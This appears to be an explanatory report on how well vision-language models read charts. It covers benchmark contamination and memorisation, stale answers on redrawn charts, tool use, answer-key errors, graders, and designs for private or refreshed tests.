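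How strongly that knowledge interferes depends on the question. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B with contexts that contradicted known facts. The model gave a building's real country instead of the one in the context 2% of the time when the building was named in words, and 83% of the time when it was shown in a picture. For the year of construction, however, the rates were 0% and 2%. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, mostly on conflicts about the colour of objects. These models, by contrast, followed the image by default, and a small set of internal components had to override it with prior knowledge.

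Text models overlook changes in a similar way. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 hard mathematics problems so that the original method no longer worked and the answer changed. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of errors repeated the old answer. The researchers read the responses that repeated it and found only one that essentially copied the response to the original problem. More often, the model had carried over a condition from the original problem that no longer applied.

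One problem, for example, asks how likely it is that three presenters chosen at a round table sit in consecutive seats. The edited version also requires a particular order, which lowers the answer from 1/12 to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong in half of 20 attempts, and in 30% of those errors it treated the new condition as the old one. Huang and colleagues call this a subtler form of memorisation, in which the model has learned a technique and applies it without checking that it fits. A model can do the same with a chart if it has learned the usual answers to such questions. Repeating the old answer would then show that the model used a shortcut, but not that the test item had leaked.

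### Why the stale rate can miss memorisation

A model can also have memorised an item without producing many stale predictions, because a variant on which the old answer is still right counts towards the total but can't yield a stale prediction. If Nigeria stays ahead on half of the population chart's variants, a model that always answers "Nigeria" has a stale rate of 50%, the highest possible for that question.

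Sometimes the models abandoned an old answer that was still right. One CharXiv question asks which of several curves lies furthest from an axis at a marked point. The curve labelled 0.13 was the answer on both the original chart and the variant shown in the paper, so simple recall would have worked, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all switched to 0.30.

The scoring can also hide repeats. GPT-4.1 mini judges whether an answer is right and allows for differences in wording, but a program checks whether two answers are the same by comparing their standardised text. If a model answers "Watching TV" the first time and "Watching television" the second, the program could therefore label this a noisy update instead of a repeat. Using GPT-4.1 mini for both checks would fix this.

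A more serious problem is that a model may recall an answer only when a particular cue is present, such as a printed value or the shape of a line. New data removes that cue. The model may then guess, and most guesses count as noisy updates. Training on test items can also damage the model's ability to read other charts, which would add more noisy updates.

In other cases, the altered picture may no longer cue the memorised answer, and the model may read it correctly. Park and colleagues found this in models they had deliberately contaminated. One question asks whether a school bus or a black SUV is closer, and a contaminated model answered correctly for both the original photograph and the altered one, which no longer looked much like the original. The researchers inspected the altered images and judged that 8 of 440 in one benchmark and 17 of 495 in the other had changed this much. Memorisation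 caused no errors in such cases, so neither accuracy nor the stale rate would reveal it.

### Older benchmarks and older models

Stale predictions are less common on the older benchmarks, the opposite of what we would expect if they mostly came from leaked test items. ChartQA came out in 2022, and developers have often included its training questions in their data. Yet it has by far the lowest stale rate, at 0.5% for the proprietary models, compared with 6.0% on CharXiv (2024) and 9.4% on ChartMuseum (2025).

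The low rate partly reflects how few errors the models make on ChartQA, but the share of those errors that repeat the old answer is also the lowest, at 7%. The type of answer may explain some of this, since a wrong number is less likely to match the old answer by chance. The models may also have memorised many ChartQA answers without using them, because they can read the printed values on the new charts. The pattern is therefore evidence against memory as the main cause of stale predictions, but not against memorisation of ChartQA.

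Text models show the opposite pattern in mathematics. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed problems by giving the model the original answer and asking for one of the original numbers. Models gave the original answer to 2.9% of reversed problems from MATH-500 (2021), 1.1% from AIME 2024 and 0.4% from AIME 2025. This fits the idea that models have memorised more of the older benchmarks, though Zhao and colleagues call their evidence only suggestive.

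Their method provides another explanation for some of the repeats. The reversed problem includes the old answer as a given fact, so a model that misreads the problem can copy it from the prompt. The repeat rate also depended heavily on the form of the question. On problems from GSM8K, an older school-level benchmark, it was 1.4% for naturally worded reversals but 5.7% for a cruder version that left the original question in the prompt. Both versions came from the same benchmark, so the benchmark's age can't explain the difference.

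Release dates provide a more direct check on ChartMuseum, because a model released before May 2025 can't have trained on its questions. Seven of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested appear to predate May 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision, and six came out later. The comparison leaves out the two Gemini 2.5 models, which had versions on both sides of the date. The stale rate averages 15.1% for the older group and 9.0% for the newer group.

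The older models make more errors overall, but stale predictions are also a slightly larger share of those errors, about 26% compared with 21% for the newer models. Without LLaVA-OneVision, the older models' share is about 24%. The models that could have trained on ChartMuseum show no sign of repeating its answers more often.

LLaVA-OneVision, which appears to date from 2024, has the highest stale rate on ChartMuseum, 27.0%. It answered only 27 of the 142 original questions correctly, and some of those answers were probably luck. A weak model that tends to name the largest or most prominent item will sometimes be right on the original question, and it will keep naming the largest or most prominent item on the variants.

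GPT-4o's training cutoff is before the release of both CharXiv and ChartMuseum, yet it has the highest stale rate of the nine proprietary models on both, at 9.7% on CharXiv and 13.5% on ChartMuseum. GPT-5.4, released in 2026, has rates of 3.1% and 9.1%. Leaked questions can't explain GPT-4o's repeats unless its developer added newer data in later training.

The models may still have seen the source charts in training, since the charts in both benchmarks were already public. A model may have learned what a chart shows from its caption or the surrounding article, then answered from that memory when the data changed. Such a model would have memorised the published chart, but not the benchmark's questions.

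### The missing control

None of these rates has a proper baseline, because nobody has measured how often the same models repeat answers on charts that they can't have memorised. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023), a study of image models, points to the right comparison. If a model associates two parts of a training image, the paper calls this correlation when models trained on similar data without that image would probably make the same association, and memorisation otherwise. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes a test that applies the same idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Researchers train a second model without the target image and its caption, then measure how much better the first model identifies objects in that image.

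Jiang and colleagues could make part of this comparison for charts with the answers they have already collected. They could treat each variant as the original and count how often a model wrongly repeats that variant's correct answer on the other variants. This rate would include repeats caused by chance, missed changes and fixed habits, but not by memory. If models repeated the real originals' answers no more often than this, the researchers would have no reason to suspect memory.

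Researchers could also check how often models repeat answers that were wrong on the original chart. A model that ignores changes in the data should repeat right and wrong answers at similar rates, while one that has memorised the benchmark should repeat right answers more often. This check would be rougher, because the questions a model originally got right and wrong differ in difficulty.

Researchers also need to control for background knowledge. Published charts usually show real data, so a well-informed model would often expect the original answer over the answer to a variant with random values. Researchers could draw new charts from unpublished real data, make ten variants of each, and have people confirm that the questions are as hard as the published ones. A model with the same stale rate on both sets would probably not be relying on memory of the published charts.

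The most convincing control would use models whose exposure to the test data is known. Park and colleagues ran such an experiment with NaturalBench, a set of paired photographs that show a similar scene under different conditions. They trained LLaVA on one photograph from each pair for three epochs and tested it on both. It scored 98.6% on the photographs it had trained on and 53.1% on their partners, while the model without this training scored about 66% on each. Exposure had a large effect, but the results include only accuracy, so we can't tell how many of the errors repeated the learned answer.

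*MATH-Perturb* allows the same comparison because Huang and colleagues edited problems from both the training and test portions of the MATH benchmark. After light edits that left the solution method unchanged, the open model MetaMath-13B's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. Researchers could do the same with ChartQA by redrawing charts from its training and validation splits. Many open models have trained on the training questions, and the charts in both splits come from the same websites. If models repeated the old answer more often on the redrawn training charts, the difference would therefore point to exposure rather than chart style.

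A controlled version would follow Singh's experiment with programming tasks and train two copies of one model on different halves of a set of new chart questions. The researchers would use only variants on which the right answer changes. For each copy, they would count how often it gives the original chart's answer:

$$\text{effect of exposure} = R_{\text{seen}} - R_{\text{unseen}}$$

Here *R* is the share of changed variants on which a copy gives the answer that was correct for the original chart. *R* should be calculated over all questions, including those whose originals the copy got wrong. Exposure helps a copy solve originals it would otherwise miss, so counting only solved questions would compare exposed and unexposed copies on different sets of questions. Varying the number of training passes, and training some copies on the question and answer without the chart, would show which kinds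 of exposure lead a copy to repeat the old answer.

The experiment would need more questions than the 142 in the ChartMuseum sample. If the old answer appeared on 9% of variants without exposure and 14% with it, a simple comparison would need about 630 independent variants per model copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Variants of one question tend to fail together, so the experiment would need more than that. With ten variants per question and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, it would need about 235 questions.

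Outsiders can't retrain a closed model, so they would have to rely on new charts. Suppose its stale rate is 9% on published charts and 4% on equally difficult new charts with the same kinds of answers. Familiarity with the published charts could then account for about 5 points. But the model might have seen some of those charts on the websites where they first appeared, so this result would not prove that the benchmark had leaked.

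## What do the scores of current models establish?

The first evidence of how well a new model reads charts is usually its score on a public benchmark. *Chartography*, a paper from the data company Surge AI, reports that the best scores without tools in July 2026 were 93% on CharXiv, 86% on ChartMuseum and 72% on ChartQAPro. The paper does not name the models or the benchmark splits behind these scores. All three scores could come from questions whose answers are public.

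The best scores may have risen since the July figures. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced models with improved vision, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also newer than those figures.

CharXiv scores are easy to misread because the benchmark has four descriptive questions for every reasoning question. The top score on Mercor's leaderboard, 95.3%, covers both types. If that score is a plain average over the 5,000 validation questions, the model could have answered every descriptive question correctly but only 76.5% of the reasoning questions.

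Surge AI also built a harder benchmark that shares the paper's name, Chartography. It has 100 questions about charts that professionals use, such as survival curves, candlestick charts and wind roses. Specialists wrote the questions, and three other experts checked each one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 45.0% at its maximum reasoning setting. Two models with public weights, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Large 3, scored 12.6% and 9.0%. These scores are low partly because Surge AI kept a question only if at least one leading model failed it.

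The main studies of altered charts used older models. The newest OpenAI model that Jiang and colleagues tested on redrawn charts was GPT-5.4, at its default setting. GPT-5.4 scores 14.1% on Chartography at that setting and 29.6% when it reasons for longer, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 39.5%. The failure rates that Jiang and colleagues found therefore probably overstate how often the best current models fail. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in LegendBench, where it handled changed legends well, but they did not change the data.

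### What tools change

Surge AI gave the models no way to run code or to crop and enlarge the image. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes Chartography scores both with and without such tools:

| Model | Without tools | With code and cropping | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 53.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 47.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 |

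Cropping helps because a vision encoder turns the image into a limited number of patches. If the model enlarges one corner of a chart, that corner gets more patches and thin lines become easier to tell apart.

Code lets the model measure instead of estimating. Suppose two tick marks on a linear axis have the values *v*₁ and *v*₂ and lie at pixel rows *y*₁ and *y*₂. The value of a mark at row *y* is then

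$$v = v_1 + \frac{y-y_1}{y_2-y_1}\,(v_2-v_1)$$

If the 0 tick is at pixel row 400, the 100 tick is at row 200 and the top of a bar is at row 310, the bar's value is 45. The model still has to find the right bar and read the two tick labels, but a program measures the positions, which is the part models do worst. Surge AI found that models without tools often picked the right curve and then misjudged its position, and that when they reasoned for longer, they often elaborated on the misreading without correcting it.

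When a model computes an answer from pixel positions, the answer comes from the chart's marks, so the model and its tools together can be said to reason visually. But a score with tools is not evidence that the model can judge a length from the image alone. Tools also hide differences between models in that ability. The scores of the three Claude models span 13 points without tools and only about 3 points with them.

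The gain from tools depends on the task. On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about professional documents, Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with them. Tools can also create a new leak, because a model with internet access may find the benchmark's published answers. A developer who reports a score with tools should therefore also report what the model could access.

### Comparison with people

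People scored 80.5% on CharXiv's reasoning questions in Wang and colleagues' original study. If the 93% from July is for reasoning questions alone, the best model scored well above people. If it is an average over CharXiv's two question types, the model's reasoning score could be as low as 65%.

On ChartMuseum, the best model scores 86%, 7 points below the 93% that Tang and colleagues reported for people. The gap could be larger on the visual questions, which make up 510 of the 1,000 in the test split. If the 86% is for that split, the model got at least 370 of the visual questions right, or 73%, because at most 490 of its 860 correct answers can be on the other questions. That minimum is 20 points above the best visual score in 2025, but people get nearly all of these questions right.

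The average human score is a rough measure of visual reasoning. People lose points on long questions because they miscount, make arithmetic mistakes or run out of patience, and some of their correct answers are marked wrong because the labels are wrong. A model can beat the average through reliable arithmetic while being worse than people at comparing two curves. Chartography has no human score. Experts reviewed its questions and answers but did not take the test, so nobody knows what a specialist would score under the same rules.

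### Wrong labels, tolerances and graders

Surge AI says that many of the remaining misses on the older benchmarks appear to come from errors in the answer keys. Its paper gives no count, and the company has an interest in showing that the older tests are no longer useful. Still, when scores are close to the maximum, even a small share of wrong answers in the key could account for many of the remaining misses.

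Suppose that 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 stored answers are wrong and that models never match a wrong one. A perfect model then scores 95%. A model that scores 93% has missed only 20 of the 950 questions whose stored answers are correct, and a second model that misses half as many scores 94%. If the two models miss different questions, the difference of 10 questions has a standard error of about 5.5, so chance could explain it and the benchmark can no longer distinguish the two models.

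A score above the ceiling would be a warning sign. With the same 50 wrong labels, a model could score 98% only by matching at least 30 of them. It might have memorised those labels, or it might make the same mistakes as whoever wrote them. The second explanation is a real possibility for ChartQAPro because commercial models drafted many of its questions.

The margin of error allowed for numerical answers also affects the score. One Chartography question asks for the median height of a four-year-old girl on a growth chart. The stored answer is 101.0 cm, and the experts accept 100 to 101 cm. ChartQA's 5% rule would accept anything from about 96 to 106 cm, so a model could pass without reading the chart closely. For a wind-speed map with an answer of 150 mph, Surge AI considers 140 to 150 mph reasonable. The 5% rule would reject 141 mph and accept 157 mph.

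Ranges set by experts suit each chart better, but they can be wrong too. A model that answered 101.5 cm to the growth-chart question was marked wrong, although Surge AI says such charts are precise to within half a centimetre in either direction.

Language models now do much of the grading. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, grades Chartography and is also the second-best model on it. Surge AI limits the risk of bias by giving the grader the stored answer and its range but not the chart, so it compares answers rather than solving the question again. The paper includes no human check of the grades. Differences in setup also affect scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 34.8% in Surge AI's test and 36.6% in Anthropic's, both at maximum effort.

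### Which claim each kind of evidence supports

*Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends treating benchmark scores as results for a particular task, not as direct evidence of general chart skill. It also recommends reporting results by chart type, answer format and the reasoning required, and adding tests with hidden labels or changed data. The table applies this advice to the main kinds of evidence.

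| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public score alone | The model gives the stored answers to these questions in this setup | Whether it read the marks, read the text, knew the facts or had memorised the answers |
| Public score with a text-only baseline | The model needs the image for most of its score | Whether it used the marks or the printed text, and whether the image triggered a memorised answer |
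| Private or newly written test | The model can answer new questions of this kind | Whether it used the marks, and whether it had seen the source charts |
| Accuracy on redrawn charts | The model's answers follow new data in familiar designs | Whether it used printed values, and whether the new charts are equally hard |
| Results by question type | The model is strong or weak on questions that require visual judgement | Whether it had memorised the answers |

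By itself, the 86% score on ChartMuseum means that a model matched 86% of answers that had been public for more than a year. Two older results make the score more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 15.2% from a transcript of the charts' text alone, so printed text is not enough to answer most of the questions. And given the share of visual questions in the test, the model that scored 86% must have answered at least 73% of those questions correctly.

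Memorisation is harder to rule out. The best model in May 2025, when the questions were new, scored 63%. If leaked answers explained the whole rise to 86%, the later model would have had to memorise 62% of the answers it would otherwise have missed. Stray copies in a web crawl probably could not cause that much memorisation, because models in Singh's experiment with programming tasks retained at most about 14% of the answers after seeing each one 64 times. Deliberate or careless training on the test could easily cause it, since Park and colleagues raised a model's MMStar score from 62% to 97% with three passes through the questions.

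GPT-5.6 Sol scores 15 points higher than GPT-5.4 on Chartography when both run at their highest settings. Surge AI published the Chartography questions only in July 2026, so models have improved at reading unfamiliar charts, and much of the rise on ChartMuseum is probably real. It is unknown how much of that rise would remain if the data changed. GPT-5.4 lost about a fifth of its ChartMuseum score on Jiang and colleagues' redrawn charts. A model that started at 86% and lost the same share would score about 70%.

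### Useful, better, or reasoning visually

Someone who uses a model to read charts does not need it to reason visually. It may instead read the printed values or measure the chart with code. The relevant score is from a test on charts like the user's own, with the tools the user will have. By that standard, Fable 5.1's 86.2% on professional charts is better evidence of usefulness than any ChartQA score, though about one answer in seven was wrong. Surge AI warns that such errors are hard to spot because a model often chooses the correct curve and formula but misreads a single value.

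The form of the input also affects scores. Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1% on OfficeQA Pro, a test about old US Treasury documents, when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text. Claude Fable 5 scored 57.9% when Databricks, which created the test, supplied the pages as images. A model reading a company's scanned reports is likely to score closer to the lower figure.

Models must be tested under equal conditions to establish that one is better than another. At default settings, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.4 on Chartography, 29.5% to 14.1%. With GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and Fable 5 still at its default, the two were level. A leaderboard that mixed settings could therefore show Fable 5 ahead or the two models level. The models must also have had equal exposure to the test, which outsiders can seldom check.

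Published margins of error can also make a lead look more certain than it is. Surge AI ran every question 20 times and gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score as 45.0% plus or minus 1.1 points. Even 2,000 independent questions would leave a margin of about 2.2 points, so the 1.1-point margin can only measure how much the score varies when the model repeats the same 100 questions. If the score is used to estimate performance on professional charts in general, the margin could be as large as 10 points. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of that uncertainty, but a lead of 2 or 3 points is still weak evidence of which model would do better on another 100 charts.

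The claim that a model reasons visually needs the most evidence. The questions must be impossible to answer from the printed text, the data must be new, and the model must have no measuring tools. A low score does not disprove the claim, because some questions also test other things, and a model could see the chart perfectly and still fail them. In one Chartography task, an engineer has to size a stone apron for a drainage pipe whose flow is below the range of the plotted curve. The professional convention is to use the curve's lowest plotted value, but models extrapolated instead.

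### Private answers

Keeping the answers private, as Wang and colleagues did with the CharXiv test split, stops models from learning them from the web. But someone then has to run or score every submission, and outsiders cannot check the labels for errors. Harvey AI has a held-out set of 120 problems for its benchmark of legal tasks, and an independent firm, Artificial Analysis, runs the models on it. Anthropic reports Artificial Analysis's results for its own models.

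A private test leaks a little each time someone uses it. Testing a model through its developer's service sends the developer the questions and charts, and an engineer or another model could work out the answers. The scores themselves also leak some information about the test. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a model that all have a true accuracy of 80% on CharXiv's 1,323 private reasoning questions. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 1.7 points too high on average, by luck. Limiting the number of submissions reduces this effect but delays results.

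### Refreshed tests

Another remedy is to replace the questions regularly. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates this for MMBench, a general benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images. The system describes what each type of task requires, then searches for matching images uploaded within the past year. Language models write a question, an answer and a plan for deriving the answer from the image. Other programs carry out the plan, and a text-only model checks whether their output leads to the same answer.

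An update produces about 5,900 questions in one to two hours for about $30. Liu and colleagues estimate that the same work would take a month or two by hand and cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. They checked answers manually and found 96.06% correct, which implies about 230 wrong labels in the full set. That error rate is acceptable for testing weak models but would hide most differences between models that score above 90%.

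The models used to build the test can affect the ranking. Liu and colleagues made a second version using Qwen3 models to describe the tasks and find the images. Qwen3-VL rose from third of six on the first version to first on the second, while Qwen2.5-VL fell from first to third. The order of the three weaker models did not change. The reversal may be due to chance, but a model could have an advantage on a test built with its developer's models.

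Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation by measuring how much Qwen2.5-VL's confidence fell when they paraphrased a question. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by an average of 0.0118 on MMBench and 0.0060 on the new questions. They read the smaller fall on the new questions as a weaker sign of memorisation. But Qwen2.5-VL came out before the models that wrote those questions, so it cannot have memorised them. Something else must have caused that fall, and it may also account for about half of the fall on MMBench.

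OpenAI took this approach in cybersecurity when it tested GPT-6 Astra on software flaws from June to August 2026, because older flaws might have been in the model's training data. Charts would need stricter rules. A chart uploaded last month may show figures from ten years ago, so the data has to be new as well as the image. Even new statistics can resemble old ones. If a country's population grows by 1% in a year, a model that has memorized last year's figure can give an answer within a 5% error margin without using the chart. Questions also stop being fresh once newer models have trained on them, so developers have to retest older models on each new version to keep the scores comparable.

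### Generated test families

A program that draws new charts can supply fresh questions indefinitely. FigureQA's scripts do this for simple plots, and Jiang and colleagues' code does it for real designs. Generating another chart takes almost no effort, but people have to review the code for every design and check that new data has not made the question harder.

A fixed set of generated charts can leak like any other test. The organisers can avoid this by generating new data for each evaluation and keeping it private until the test is over. If the generator is public, however, a developer can use it to produce millions of practice charts. A model trained on these charts would do well on new ones from the same generator without having seen any of the test items, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it reads charts from elsewhere.

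### Disclosure of training data

Disclosing training data helps others interpret a score, though it does not prevent leaks. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's training data as a mix of public web content, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, with a cutoff of June 2026. That is too general to show whether the model trained on ChartQA's training split or on copies of ChartMuseum. A list of datasets would also miss test questions that leaked through synthetic data, since a model that has learned a question can reproduce it in the data it generates.

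Developers who fully disclosed their training data would reveal trade secrets and could face copyright claims. They could instead list the benchmark training sets they used, how they removed test items, and how many items in each test had a match in the training data. This report should leave out the matching questions and answers, because publishing them would add another copy for later crawls to collect.

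Fable 5.1's training cutoff falls before the release of Chartography, so the model had probably not seen the questions when it scored 42.6% without tools. It may have seen some of the charts, since 81 of the 100 came from the web. Surge AI has since put all the questions and answers online, so a model with a later cutoff may have trained on them.
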